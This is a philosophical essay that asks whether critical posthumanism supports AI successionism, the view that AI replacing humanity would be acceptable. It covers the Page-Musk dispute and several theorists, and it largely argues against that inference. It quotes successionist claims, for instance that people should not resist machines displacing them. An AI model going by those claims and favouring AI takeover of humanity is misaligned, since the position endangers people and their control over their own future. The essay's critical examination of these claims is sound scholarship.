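# Critical posthumanism and the replacement of humanity by AI

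## What critical posthumanism is, and what AI succession means

Critical posthumanism is a body of academic theory that criticises humanism and its picture of the human, without aiming to replace human beings. Philosophers, literary scholars and feminist theorists have worked on it since the 1980s. AI succession is a future in which AI systems take humanity's place as the dominant or only intelligent beings on Earth, and some technologists think this would be good. Both groups deny that humans are a separate and superior kind of being, so the technologists' view can superficially look like the conclusion of the theorists' argument.

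The best-known case of a technologist talking this way is Google co-founder Larry Page's argument with Elon Musk at a party Musk hosted in Napa Valley on 18 July 2015, which the physicist Max Tegmark recalls in *Life 3.0* (2017). Page held that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in the evolution of the cosmos, and that things would almost certainly turn out well if people left digital minds free. He thought life could spread through the galaxy only in digital form. Musk kept asking how he could be so sure that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. At times Page called him a "specieist" (usually spelled "speciesist"), meaning someone who treats a form of life as inferior just because it is based on silicon rather than carbon.

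Musk told a harsher version under oath on 28 April 2026, as the first witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he co-founded. According to The Ringer's *Elon Musk Takes the Stand for … Uh, Humanity?* (2026), he told the jurors that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine as long as AI survived. He also testified that OpenAI exists because of the insult, according to Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026).

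Musk's testimony calls for caution because he was seeking more than $150 billion in damages and had an interest in making Google's founder sound reckless. The jury rejected his case three weeks later, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The date of the quarrel is also uncertain. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* summarises a biography by Walter Isaacson that places it at a birthday party in 2013. Tegmark wrote long before the lawsuit, and in his account Page predicts a good outcome but doesn't say that human extinction would be acceptable. Only in Musk's testimony is Page clearly indifferent to the fate of people, rather than just optimistic about AI.

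Whichever version is right, the insult raises the question of whether criticism of the belief in human superiority supports letting AI take over. A critic of the pro-replacement view told Vox that humanism does have a history of wrongly denying feelings, intelligence or moral standing to other living things, and that people who have left those errors behind find it very easy to go "one step further". Answering the question requires defining the key terms first, because people on all sides use those terms loosely.

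### The vocabulary

In this debate, humanism is the tradition that treats "the human" as the source and measure of value, and usually pictures that human as a rational, autonomous individual. In *The Posthuman* (2013), the philosopher Rosi Braidotti takes Leonardo da Vinci's Vitruvian Man as humanism's emblem, in which one well-proportioned male body represents everyone.

Anthropocentrism means putting humans at the centre in describing the world, in knowing it or in deciding what matters morally. A planner who values a wetland only because it reduces flood damage to nearby houses is being anthropocentric, even if she holds no grand theory of human nature. Human exceptionalism is the theory that humans differ in kind from all other beings and rank above them. An example is the old belief that animals are mechanisms without feeling, and that beating a dog therefore does not wrong it.

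Speciesism is giving a being more or less moral weight merely because of its species, for instance by counting a pig's pain for less than an equal human pain just because it is a pig's. Somebody who favours a person over a chatbot because people certainly suffer and chatbots perhaps do not has a reason other than species, whether or not it is a good one. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) explains Page's insult as a complaint that Musk cares more about humans than about a "potentially sentient" AI. But by Tegmark's account, Page had said over dinner that same evening that the question of whether machines would be conscious was a red herring. This weakens his charge, because the familiar objection to speciesism towards animals rests on the fact that animals can suffer, and it applies to a machine only if something in the machine can be wronged.

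New materialism is a family of theories that treat matter as active and humans as one part of material processes. A new materialist would describe digestion, for example, as human cells, gut bacteria and food all acting on one another, with the person as one result, rather than as a person digesting a meal. Braidotti (2016), in *Posthuman Critical Theory*, points to Jane Bennett's idea of "vibrant matter" and Karen Barad's work on how humans and nonhumans interact. New materialism and critical posthumanism overlap heavily. The cultural theorist Stefan Herbrechter, in *Critical Posthumanism, Now*, thinks feminist new materialism has arguably become the most influential strand of posthumanism.

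Transhumanism is the programme of using technology to take humans beyond their present biological limits. In Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, for example, the investor Peter Thiel says he wants people to be able to change their heart, mind and whole body.

The definition of AI succession covers two rather different futures. In one, AI systems run every government, laboratory and factory, and people live on as their dependants. In the other, which Musk says he put to Page, the people are gone. AI successionism is the view that AI succession would be good or right, or that nobody should resist it. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and reward), holds this view. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that succession to AI is inevitable, that the machines may "displace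 us from existence", and that we should not resist. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only successionist symposium on how to build a "Worthy Successor".

A person can expect AI succession without being a successionist. Musk, for example, fears it and says this fear is why he helped found OpenAI.

### Where the critique of "the human" came from

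None of the founding texts of critical posthumanism is about AI taking over, though two of them are very much about machines.

Critical posthumanism's most quoted line is older than the field. "Man is an invention of recent date", the French philosopher Michel Foucault wrote at the end of *The Order of Things* in 1966, and perhaps one nearing its end. He added that man might vanish like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea. Foucault was describing an arrangement of knowledge, not the human species, although out of context the passage reads like a forecast of extinction. In his account, "man" became central to European knowledge after the foundations of Classical thought gave way at the end of the eighteenth century. If the new arrangement also collapsed, the figure of man would disappear, but human beings would still exist. The philosopher Étienne Balibar observes that recent arguments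 over "post-humanist" approaches in anthropology have revived interest in the reasoning behind the line.

Braidotti places Foucault in a generation of French radicals who had lost patience with the Communist parties and complained that even Marxism still exalted "Man" as the motor of history. In her account, their anti-humanism meant giving up this idea of Man so that they could ask what particular people had done, and to whom.

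Donna Haraway's "A Cyborg Manifesto" followed in 1985. A cyborg is a cybernetic organism, a living body that technology extends. Haraway used it to challenge categories that people thought were natural, such as gender and race, and oppositions such as nature and culture. Herbrechter, in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, recalls the mood as jubilant and subversive. He is less enthusiastic about what came next, when hybrids and blurred boundaries were marketed as lifestyles. He also points out that Haraway's cyborg is still a biological creature that cannot leave its body, and that her later work turned towards companion species and justice between species. Her work is therefore hard to read as a step towards Page's digital galaxy.

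According to V-A-C's summary, N. Katherine Hayles's *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) argues that "information" gradually displaced the body in the prevailing models of the human over the twentieth century, through cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), artificial-life research, and science fiction. Herbrechter explains that Hayles used the past tense in the title to show that the transhumanist wish was already at work when cybernetics began. One of her main examples is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who dreamed of downloading a person's consciousness into a computer. Hayles thinks he treats a thin, abstract notion of information as though it captured everything in human thought, when information and bodies are inseparable.

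Tegmark says Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) inspired a whole generation of "digital utopians", as he calls people who think as Page does. So one of the founding books of posthumanist theory is in large part an attack on one of the founders of the view that people now sometimes derive from it.

Braidotti's *The Posthuman* (2013) did much to gather these ideas into a programme. Early in the book, she admits that she is "none too fond of Humanism" but insists that philosophical anti-humanism is different from hatred of people. To make this distinction, she discusses a 2007 school shooting in Finland whose perpetrator had posted a video of himself in a T-shirt with the words "Humanity is overrated". She also calls talk of human extinction "downright silly" with the world population approaching eight billion. That was an aside about ecology and shouldn't be used as an argument about AI,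 but it does show how far replacement was from her mind.

Herbrechter divides the field's history into rough phases. The first focused on the cyborg and the prosthesis, and the second coincided with digitalisation and increasingly autonomous AI. In the present phase, ecology and the ties between humans and other living things have become central.

### Braidotti's two strands

In *Posthuman Critical Theory*, Braidotti describes the posthuman turn as the meeting of two lines of criticism that have separate histories and only sometimes overlap.

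One line of criticism is aimed at "Man" as the universal model of the human. Braidotti argues that this model is supposed to describe everybody but actually describes someone male, white, urban, heterosexual, a speaker of the standard language and a full citizen of a recognised state, and that everyone else counts as less human. Feminist, postcolonial and anti-racist writers built this case, often by contrasting European talk of universal humanity with the record of colonial violence. Braidotti opens *The Posthuman* with the conclusion that not all of us can be certain we have always been human.

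The other line of criticism is aimed at the ranking of species and at the human being as *anthropos*, the member of one species that has put itself above the rest and treats them as raw material. Its proponents draw on biology, the study of animals and, above all, the environmental crisis, and they demand ecological justice.

A person can accept the complaint about "Man" without accepting the complaint about ranking species, and vice versa. Many people accept the first and conclude that humanism should finally keep its promises. Braidotti says as much of the postcolonial critics, who in her view did not fully reject humanism's basic premises, and she lists living alternatives such as the African humanism known as Ubuntu. Someone who stops there holds a wider humanism and has no objection to the human species as such. Someone else could campaign against the ranking of species while blaming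 "humanity" as a whole, as though a Bangladeshi farmer and an oil executive had done the same things.

Figures in *The Posthuman* show why Braidotti wants critics to consider both species and "Man". She reports that in 2003 the European Union was subsidising its livestock by US$803 per cow, while national income per head in Ethiopia was US$120. A critic interested only in species would see an exploited animal on its way to slaughter, and one interested only in "Man" would see an abandoned population, but both are part of a single economy.

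Page's charge against Musk draws only on the second strand. It concerns species, or at least carbon and silicon, and leaves out the question of which humans have been speaking for humanity. That omission matters a good deal once someone proposes to replace all humans.

Braidotti explicitly rejects the transhumanist project of enhancement because she thinks it reduces the human to a brain and its computing power. She also refuses to treat "posthuman" as a term of praise, since differences of class, sex and race do not disappear when technology improves. Still, she describes her work as technophilic and sees liberating potential in new technologies, whereas Herbrechter recommends starting from scepticism about technology.

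### After the human, or after humanism

Much of the confusion comes from the word "posthumanism" itself. Herbrechter points out that it can be read as *post-human-ism*, which is talk about the posthuman (whatever being comes after us), or as *post-humanism*, which is talk that comes after the set of ideas called humanism. A magazine feature about people merging with their devices is posthumanist in the first sense. An essay on who was left out of "the rights of man" is posthumanist in the second, and its author may have no opinion about technology.

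Herbrechter goes further and says that the popular story, in which people used to be human and technology is now turning them into something else, should be called transhumanism, not posthumanism. "Trans" means beyond, and implies that there is something to overcome and a place to arrive at. The meaning of "post" is less clear. He borrows from the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, who described the postmodern as a rewriting of modernity more than a period that follows it. In the same way, critical posthumanists keep working through humanism and retain parts of it. Herbrechter thinks it would be short-sighted to throw out humanism's cultural and political achievements, and he singles out careful reading as a humanist skill that people now need badly.

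He objects to humanism's exclusivity and its habit of defining humans as radically different from animals and technical objects, but he doesn't want anyone to overcome or negate the human as such. He says one cannot afford to be "antihuman", "only antianthropocentric". Humans became what they are through their involvement with other organisms and with tools, which theorists call entanglement, and he thinks this gives them a special responsibility to protect the biosphere for as many of its inhabitants as possible. He says we should work to get AI "to assist us", not to make sure that it can replace us. He also doubts that AI will ever be able to replace humans, but that is a forecast about technology, and someone who thinks it is wrong can still accept everything else he says.

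On Herbrechter's reading, then, a successionist who cites "posthumanism" in support has confused two different meanings of the word. But Herbrechter does not consider the matter settled, and I think it would be premature to do so.

They differ over how far the two can be kept apart. Many posthumanists have adopted the claim that humans were technological from the beginning, since tools shaped the hand and the brain. Herbrechter calls this something of an own goal. A transhumanist can reply that if we have always been technological, we need not resist becoming more so, which leaves the posthumanist with little to say. He also thinks that posthumanist writers have often failed to see how they supply technological capitalism with ideas.

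### Four questions for sorting a text

Usage is also inconsistent outside the field. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology lists critical posthumanism and new materialism among the "posthumanist positions", then describes transhumanism as breaking down human exceptionalism in the way that "other posthumanisms" purport to. In *Sarah Bakewell on Posthumanism, Transhumanism, and What it Actually Means to Be “Human”*, Bakewell uses "posthumanism" for the wish to see the Earth without people. She discusses it alongside the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, a half-serious campaign from 1991 that asks people to stop having children for the planet's sake. Because the label reveals so little about a text's position, it is safer to ask four questions about any text that uses it.

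Herbrechter distinguishes between a "post" that comes after humanism, as a set of ideas, and one that comes after the human. An author who never mentions humanism in this sense is almost certainly writing about a successor to the human.

Critical posthumanists, as Herbrechter describes them, start from the fact that minds have bodies, and they look for allies among other living creatures that have both. Transhumanists want to push the body to its limits and, eventually, to move beyond biology. Page saw the body as an obstacle to travel.

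Critical posthumanists tend to favour a flat ontology, the view that no kind of thing is more real or fundamental than another. This view does not by itself settle what matters morally, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that one sort of mind deserves to inherit the Earth. Successionists generally still rank kinds of being, but put AI at the top instead of humans.

Whether humans remain is not enough to distinguish one vision of the future from another. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement and the successionists can both envision a future without humans, but the movement hopes for forests and the successionists hope for computers.

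The table applies the questions to four positions. The last, accelerationism, is the view that capitalist and technological change should speed up. Some accelerationists, including the philosopher Nick Land, expect this change to leave humans behind.

| Position | "Post" comes after | Bodies | Ranking of beings | Do humans remain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical posthumanism | Humanism | Minds depend on living bodies | Rejects it | Yes, with duties to other beings |
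| Transhumanism | Present human biology | Technology improves them, perhaps until nobody needs them | Enhanced above unenhanced | Yes, in altered form |
| AI successionism | Human dominance, or humans altogether | Optional, since minds can be digital | More capable minds above humans | Perhaps not, and that is acceptable |
| Accelerationism | Humanism for some, humans for others | Of little account where machines take the lead | Often by intelligence | Depends on the version |

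Page is hard to place because accounts of his views differ. Business Insider (2023), drawing on an account in *The New York Times*, reports that he said humans would eventually merge with machines, which is a transhumanist's answer to the last question. In Musk's testimony, Page gives a successionist's answer. No version puts him in the first row. He objected to ranking carbon above silicon, but then ranked digital life higher by describing it as the next step in cosmic evolution.

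## Does rejecting human superiority imply accepting replacement?

Page denied that carbon ranks above silicon, and he also held that digital life is the natural next step. Someone can accept the denial without the prediction or the approval that came with it. To get from "humans have no special rank" to "AI may replace humans", a successionist has to add several further premises. Written out in full, the inference looks like this:

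1. Humans have no special rank. Being human does not by itself make a being worth more than a being of another kind.
2. AI successors would be worth more than the humans they replaced.
3. The worth of humans and the worth of AIs lie on one scale, so people can add and compare them.
4. The gains to the successors would make up for the loss of the humans.
5. Someone has the right to make the exchange.
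6. Therefore it is acceptable for AI to replace humanity.

Critical posthumanists argue for only one of these claims, that humans are not the highest kind of being. Accepting it removes the objection that humans must not be replaced because they rank highest, but it gives no reason to replace them. Humans also still have an interest in their own survival, which is a separate ground for objecting to replacement.

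Philosophers who defend replacement usually do so on other grounds. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, starts from duties to future generations. He thinks that if people can provide a significantly better world for those who come later, at a comparatively small cost to themselves, they have a strong moral reason to do it. He also finds it plausible that people will soon be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits they choose. He concludes that humans should engineer their own extinction so that the planet's resources can go into making artificial creatures with better lives. This argument contains nearly everything in the numbered list. "Better lives" assumes both that the successors would be worth more and that someone can compare them with us, and "comparatively small cost" assumes that their gains make up for our loss. Some writers,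 such as Dietrich in *After The Humans Are Gone*, add that replacement would benefit other species.

In a passage that Tech Policy Press quotes, the successionist Daniel Faggella defines a "worthy successor" as a being that would surpass all humans combined in both ability and moral importance. Such a being would be worth more than humanity by definition. The definition doesn't show that any actual AI would fit it, or that greater worth would give an AI the right to take anyone's place. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists Faggella among the more nuanced successionists because he explicitly opposes human torment and destruction, but notes that his position still allows a digital species to replace humanity.

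### Three kinds of anthropocentrism

Anthropocentrism can be descriptive, epistemic or moral, and rejecting each kind has different consequences. This complicates a reply successionists might make, that the posthumanist claim about rank implies more than it seems to because posthumanists reject anthropocentrism altogether.

Descriptive anthropocentrism puts humans at the centre of its description of the world. In *Three Types of Anthropocentrism*, the philosopher Ben Mylius compares it to heliocentrism, since an astronomer who puts the sun at the centre of the solar system is not claiming that the sun is the most valuable thing in it. A textbook of human anatomy is anthropocentric in this harmless way because it covers only humans. A more doubtful version treats humans as the point at which evolution finished. Mylius cites the claim by Darwin's contemporary Alfred Russel Wallace that evolution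 stops at the human head, and observes that the "end" of evolution easily shifts from meaning its latest product to meaning its purpose. Anyone who rejects this version has to accept that humans are one product of evolution among many and that others may follow, but this doesn't settle which others ought to follow. Page makes the same shift from describing evolution to assigning it a purpose when he calls digital life desirable because it is the next step in cosmic evolution.

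The political theorist Tim Hayward, in *Anthropocentrism* (1997), argues that neither the descriptive mistake nor the moral one entails the other. A biologist who thinks humans arrived by accident may still believe that only humans matter morally, and a believer who thinks God made the Earth for humans may still think that cruelty to a horse wrongs the horse. Hayward concludes that critics of human-centred ethics cannot rely on Copernicus or Darwin and need a separate moral argument. The same applies to successionists.

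Epistemic anthropocentrism means knowing things from a human standpoint, which nobody can entirely give up. Mylius, who calls a closely related idea "perceptual" anthropocentrism, notes that human eyes generally detect light only between about 380 and 800 nanometres and human ears detect sound only between about 20 hertz and 20 kilohertz. Instruments extend the range, but a human still has to read them. Other animals are presumably limited to their own standpoints too. Hayward finds a similar limit in ethics. If a philosopher claimed that something had value even though it resembled nothing humans already value, no one would know how to act on the claim. Admitting this limit gives people no reason to accept replacement, and it should make them cautious about claims that an AI's existence would be worth more than theirs, because humans would be making that judgement by human standards.

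Moral anthropocentrism means giving human interests exclusive or arbitrarily preferential consideration. This is the kind of anthropocentrism that could matter for replacement. Hayward thinks "anthropocentrism" is a bad name for it because the actual faults are narrower. They are speciesism and what he calls human chauvinism, a disposition to keep revising the criteria for moral concern so that humans always come out ahead. For example, a chauvinist who held that only toolmakers count would switch the criterion to grammar after learning that chimpanzees make tools.

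A person can be free of both faults and still care especially about her own species. Hayward cites the philosopher Mary Midgley, who held that people are right to have a particular regard for their own kin and their own kind. A father can put his daughter first without thinking that she outranks the neighbours' children, but he cannot consistently let her trivial wishes override their vital needs. Similarly, Hayward says that people using human standards may have to put a vital nonhuman interest above a trivial human one, such as a whale's life above a cheaper lipstick. Rejecting moral anthropocentrism means that human interests no longer take priority automatically, but the human interest in staying alive is not trivial and still counts in full.

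Hayward also warned that sweeping attacks on anthropocentrism let opponents dismiss environmental critics as misanthropes. A reply with nearly the same title, *Anthropocentrism* (2018), objects that self-love alone is an inadequate basis for environmental concern. That may be right, but it supports extending concern beyond humans, while successionists need an argument for reducing concern for humans.

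### Do the two beliefs go together in practice?

There is very little evidence on whether people who reject human superiority tend in practice to welcome replacement, and the nearest study is about call centres. Science in Poland describes three experiments by Artur Modliński of the University of Lodz and Rebecca K. Trump of Loyola University Maryland, with 525 Polish and American participants. People who believed more strongly in human superiority found it easier to trust customer-service chatbots, especially when the researchers presented automation as an improvement to routine processes, while people with weaker beliefs were more likely to see automation as a threat to jobs and human autonomy.

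If rejecting human superiority made people readier to let machines take over, one would expect the opposite result. Modliński explains the finding by saying that believers in human superiority think routine work is beneath people. He says these participants did not notice that existing staff could lose their jobs, and he suspects they would expect people to cope easily because they see humans as exceptional. He also thinks the result could reverse for creative work, which these participants regard as properly human. The finding about complaints lines may therefore not hold for illustration, and it would be rash to extend it to the end of humanity.

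A survey that asked directly about replacing humanity would still not settle whether one belief implies the other. If 90% of people who denied human superiority also welcomed AI succession, enthusiasm for technology might have led them to both beliefs, or most of them might have made the same mistake in reasoning. The implication holds only if nobody can consistently accept the first belief and reject the second, and Herbrechter, who opposes anthropocentrism and wants AI to assist people, appears to do that. The survey would also need careful wording, because psychologists have found that many people think every animal should put its own species first, a view about loyalty that requires no belief about rank.

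*The Speciesism Debate* similarly argues that speciesism would not be correct just because surveys showed that a great majority of people were speciesists. Such research can be useful more indirectly, by helping to test whether an intuition is reliable. If people reached speciesist judgements quickly and opposing ones only after sustained reflection, that would arguably be a reason to distrust the quick ones. Researchers could test enthusiasm for AI succession in the same way.

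### Adding up worth

To examine the other premises, suppose that 8 billion humans each have a value of 1 and 1 million AIs each have a value of 100,000. The humans' total value is 8 billion and the AIs' is 100 billion, so replacing the humans with the AIs makes the total 12.5 times larger.

Belief in human superiority makes little difference here. Suppose a speciesist counts every human ten times over, just for being human. The human total rises to 80 billion, which is still the smaller total. On these figures, a person can believe that humans rank above everything else and still accept replacement, as long as the extra weight they give humans is finite. Denying human superiority is neither sufficient nor necessary for the successionist's conclusion.

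The result depends instead on the figure of 100,000, which is invented. At a value of 8,000 per AI the two totals are equal, and below that the humans' total is larger. Nobody can measure whether an AI is worth 100,000 or 5,000. If nothing can go well or badly for the AI itself, many ethicists would put the figure at 0.

The comparison also leaves out the possibility of keeping both. Humans and AIs together come to 108 billion, which is better than either alone. To prefer replacement, a successionist has to assume, as Shiller does, that humans are using resources that could support more successors. In this example humanity is worth as much as 80,000 AIs, so someone who trusts the arithmetic should keep the humans unless doing so would mean giving up more than 80,000 of the million AIs. This margin is fairly comfortable, but it shrinks as the successors become more valuable. If each were worth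 10 million humans, humanity would be worth only 800 of them.

This calculation assumes that 1 and 100,000 are amounts of the same thing, which critics of hierarchy deny. If the worth of a human life and the worth of an AI's existence have no common unit, the totals can't be compared, any more than eight kilograms can be compared with a hundred hours, and the calculation doesn't support replacement.

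Mylius, writing about environmental philosophy rather than AI, gives a reason to distrust the scale. He describes researchers who study a capacity in humans, such as language, drop the word "human" from its name, treat it as the capacity in general, and then claim that only humans have it. He compares them to British colonisers who looked for currency, written texts and British-style institutions in Australia, found none, and concluded that Indigenous peoples had no civilisation. He wonders whether even the concept of valuing has this problem, since it is unclear whether a tree values sunlight as a means or as an end.

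A score of 100,000 for an AI may have a similar origin. If the people who design the scale give points for reasoning and planning because humans are proud of those abilities, an AI that does more of them will score very highly, and a coral reef will score close to nothing. Humans would then rank below the AI only because the scale gives more points for more of what humans value in themselves.

An opponent of replacement who denies that there is a common scale, however, can no longer say that the loss of humanity outweighs the gains to the successors, so she needs a different reason. *Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça 2024) argues that humanity as a whole has absolute value because humans can feel, are conscious and can reason, and that people should therefore prevent its extinction. It considers a successor only in case something like climate change or an incurable virus pushes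 humanity to the brink, when the successor might preserve that value and hand it on. The argument does not have to appeal to species membership, because it grounds human worth in traits that an AI might one day share, but if this value is absolute, a larger quantity of something else does not cancel it.

Even if a successionist insists on the common scale, compensation remains a problem. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) explains that on the "Total View", the better of two states of affairs is always the one with more total value. Total utilitarians, who want to maximise that total, treat people as "containers" of value, so in principle it makes no difference if the value moves from a human container to a larger artificial one. But the humans who lose their lives receive none of the gains, just as a factory owner who poisons one village does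 not compensate it by making another village rich.

Torres sorts views about extinction partly by why extinction would be bad. On "equivalence" views, it is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct. On "further-loss" views, it is also bad because of what the future would then lack. Total utilitarians, who hold a further-loss view, may be the easiest to persuade to accept replacement, although they think extinction is worse than people with equivalence views do. They care about the lost value, and AIs might supply plenty of it. Torres mentions estimates that the universe could hold at least 10^58 digital people.

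The philosopher Jan Narveson holds an equivalence view. He sees nothing bad in people voluntarily having no children, even if the species eventually ends, and he sees no duty to keep humanity going. Because he counts only what is good or bad for particular people, his view also seems to imply no duty to create worthier successors. He could tolerate a voluntary end to humanity without regarding AI successors as a reason for it.

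Even if replacing humanity with AIs increased total value, that would not automatically give anyone the right to do it. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs, even though more people would survive. Torres cites Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who approaches extinction through contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that no one could reasonably reject. She argues that people could not reasonably reject a principle permitting extinction if it had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of anyone alive now. Killing people who want to live fails that condition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* says that humanity has largely set its own goals until now. It treats surrendering this ability to AIs as a danger in itself, and says that an ideology urging people to do so could soon gain traction.

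### The parity argument

The critic of hierarchy can also argue against replacement from the equality of species. Deliberately wiping out a species is a serious wrong, and no species ranks above or below another, so wiping out humans is as objectionable as wiping out any other species. A conservationist who condemns whalers for destroying a species of whale cannot consistently accept the end of humanity on the grounds that humans are just one species among many. If AIs count as a species too, equality protects them once they exist, but it doesn't entitle them to replace another species.

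Successionists can reply that they rank individual minds, for instance by intelligence, and not species. This is consistent, but they can then no longer appeal to the equality of species, and they have to defend a ranking of minds that posthumanists also reject.

One objection to the parity argument is that it proves too little. Beetle species die out unnoticed, and few people are troubled by it. Treating human extinction as exactly as bad as that would be consistent with equality, but it would lower the standing of humans without doing much for beetles. Braidotti herself remarks that the global economy is already post-anthropocentric, in the sense that it puts all species equally at the disposal of the market. She regards this as a threat to the planet and wants an egalitarianism that raises the standing of other species instead.

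In her essay on posthuman critical theory, Braidotti takes ecological justice to mean extending concern to beings that have had too little of it. She also warns that "disloyalty to our species is no easy matter". She is describing the painful work of gaining critical distance from familiar habits of thought, though the phrase sounds like something a successionist might say.

The objection about the beetle needs a better answer than good intentions. The loss of a species is only one of the things wrong with wiping out humanity, which would also mean killing 8 billion individuals who have plans and dread death, or at least thwarting what most of them want. Torres notes that nearly everyone, including most people who favour human extinction, agrees that suffering and involuntary early death are bad. Human extinction could therefore be much worse overall than the beetle's, even if the loss of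 either species is equally bad in itself. This argument does not require ranking species, because the same reasoning would apply to any other animal with a comparable mental life.

Successionists could use this reply to support their own view. If a richer mental life makes human extinction worse than the extinction of a beetle species, then an AI with a still richer life would seem to matter even more. But a reason not to kill someone doesn't make it permissible to replace them with someone else. People may think a person's hopes and attachments help explain why killing her is wrong, but nobody concludes that a neighbour with more hopes and attachments may take her kidneys. A total utilitarian will reject this distinction, or accept it only as a useful rule of thumb, and the parity argument is unlikely to persuade her. Anyone else can accept that humans have richer lives than beetles without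 having to accept that AI should replace humans.

The other objection is that equality gives no guidance when the interests of species conflict. A doctor who treats a child for malaria kills an enormous number of parasites. Almost everyone thinks she should treat the child, but the principle that no species ranks above another does not explain why.

A sociological critic of Braidotti's species egalitarianism raises a version of this worry. The critic does not want to restore human supremacy and agrees that humans share a great deal with other living things, but argues that Braidotti says too little about what distinguishes humans, such as language, self-awareness and moral judgement. Without an account of these differences, a theorist may ascribe the same moral agency to every kind of being and put human rights on the same level as the supposed rights of anything else, whether living, geological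 or technological. The critic also finds Braidotti's "we" too broad. If animals, seeds, cells and machines are all subjects, calling something a subject no longer distinguishes it from anything else.

The inclusion of technology matters most for the question of replacement, because a theorist who puts people and software on the same level has given up the most obvious reason for preferring people.

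Posthumanists have an answer to part of this. Braidotti asks for a non-hierarchical relationship to other life that still recognises the different degrees of intelligence, ability and creativity in all organisms. A posthumanist can say that, as far as anyone knows, only humans can take responsibility for what happens to other species, and that this gives them extra duties but not a higher rank. Similarly, adults have duties that babies don't, but few people infer that adults are worth more.

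Posthumanists offer less guidance on how to settle actual conflicts. Braidotti calls for "careful negotiation" to build alliances between human and nonhuman agents, along with detailed maps of who holds power over whom. That is reasonable advice for a dispute over a river, where people can speak for the fish and farmers can give up some water, but a malaria parasite has nothing to concede. Hayward's distinction between vital and trivial interests doesn't help much either, because survival is at stake for both the child and the parasite. The doctor is justified in killing the parasite because the child can suffer and, as far as anyone can tell, the parasite can't. This is a difference between individuals, and the critic is right that it doesn't follow from species equality.

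The lack of guidance does not help the successionist, however, because a principle that leaves open who should win a conflict does not imply that AI should win. Replacement also differs from malaria in that people would have to create the conflict first. The parasite is already in the child's body, whereas AIs that could flourish only in a world without humans do not yet exist, and people can decline to build them.

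## Entanglement: whether a successor can be separated from humans and the living world

Adding up the worth of humans and of AIs assumes that they are two groups and that one could carry on without the other. Theorists of entanglement question this because they think organisms and technologies do not exist as separate things before they relate to each other. If they are right, the idea of a handover from humans to AI may be flawed, whatever the two are worth. The idea of entanglement draws on five thinkers in particular, whose claims vary widely in strength.

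### From mitochondria to language models

The biologist Lynn Margulis supplied the example that many of the others use. Nearly every kind of cell in the human body contains mitochondria, tiny structures that produce most of the cell's energy. In the 1960s Margulis argued that they descend from bacteria that lived on their own until one got inside another cell and stayed there. An important piece of evidence, which Hayles cites in an interview in Love & Philosophy's *Rethinking Cognition*, is that mitochondria have their own DNA, separate from the DNA in the cell's nucleus. The merger gave cells far more energy and made animals possible, so human beings are the result of a partnership between species.

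Hayles also attributes to Margulis the bolder claim that symbiosis, in which different species live in close association, drove evolution more than natural selection did. Mitochondrial DNA is evidence that a merger happened, but it doesn't establish this bolder claim, because natural selection can still explain why the merged cells did so well. Hayles also told Damiani (2025), in *When We Became Posthuman*, that nonhuman cells in the body outnumber human cells by about ten to one. That figure is outdated, and more recent estimates put the numbers roughly level.

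Donna Haraway calls this kind of partnership "sympoiesis", or making-with. Hayles explains to Damiani that the word is a response to "autopoiesis", or self-making, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used for how a living system produces and maintains itself. One of Haraway's examples in *Staying with the Trouble* (2016) is the Hawaiian bobtail squid, which hides from predators below it by giving off light that matches the moonlight above. The light comes from bacteria that the squid takes in from the sea soon after hatching. These bacteria also help to build the squid, whose light organ does not develop properly without them.

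Haraway moves from biology to ethics through "making kin", her term for taking on lasting obligations to beings one is not related to by birth, including animals. Herbrechter counts her among the founding figures of posthumanism, but she has declined the label. In *Staying with the Trouble* she says we are compost, not posthuman, because living things are always feeding on one another and turning into one another.

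Karen Barad, a physicist by training, makes the most radical claim of the five, that things become distinct only through their relation. In *Meeting the Universe Halfway* (2007), Barad calls this "intra-action" because "interaction" suggests that two things exist first and then affect each other. Barad's main evidence comes from quantum physics. When light passes through two narrow slits, it forms a striped pattern on a screen, as overlapping waves would. If the apparatus also records which slit each particle of light goes through, the stripes disappear. Following the physicist Niels Bohr, Barad concludes that light has no settled nature as a wave or a particle apart from the apparatus that measures it.

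Physicists still disagree about how to interpret such experiments, and Hayles reminds Damiani that the indeterminacy exists on a very small scale. A person and a chatbot can shape each other deeply, but it was always definite which of them was the person, so intra-action is at most a helpful analogy when applied to AI.

In *Vibrant Matter* (2010), the political theorist Jane Bennett discusses the blackout of August 2003, when power plants and transmission lines in Ohio failed and the failures spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity. She describes the grid as an assemblage, a working collection of very different things, including wires, software, electromagnetic fields, laws and the profit motive, and it has no single controller. Nobody decided on the blackout, and the electricity took routes that nobody had chosen. An explanation that mentioned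 only human decisions would leave out some of the causes.

The philosopher Jan Rehmann (2026), in *Like a Face Drawn in the Sand*, argues that Barad's account of active matter makes the people who act disappear, and so absolves them of responsibility at a time of ecological danger. A successionist might welcome this, because if matter is simply rearranging itself into AI, nobody has to justify the result. Barad would object, since *Meeting the Universe Halfway* insists that people are accountable for the relations they help to make. Bennett is more hesitant about blaming individuals. But the causes of an event need not share the blame in proportion to their contributions. A falling branch and a power company can both contribute to a blackout, but only the company could have foreseen it and trimmed the tree.

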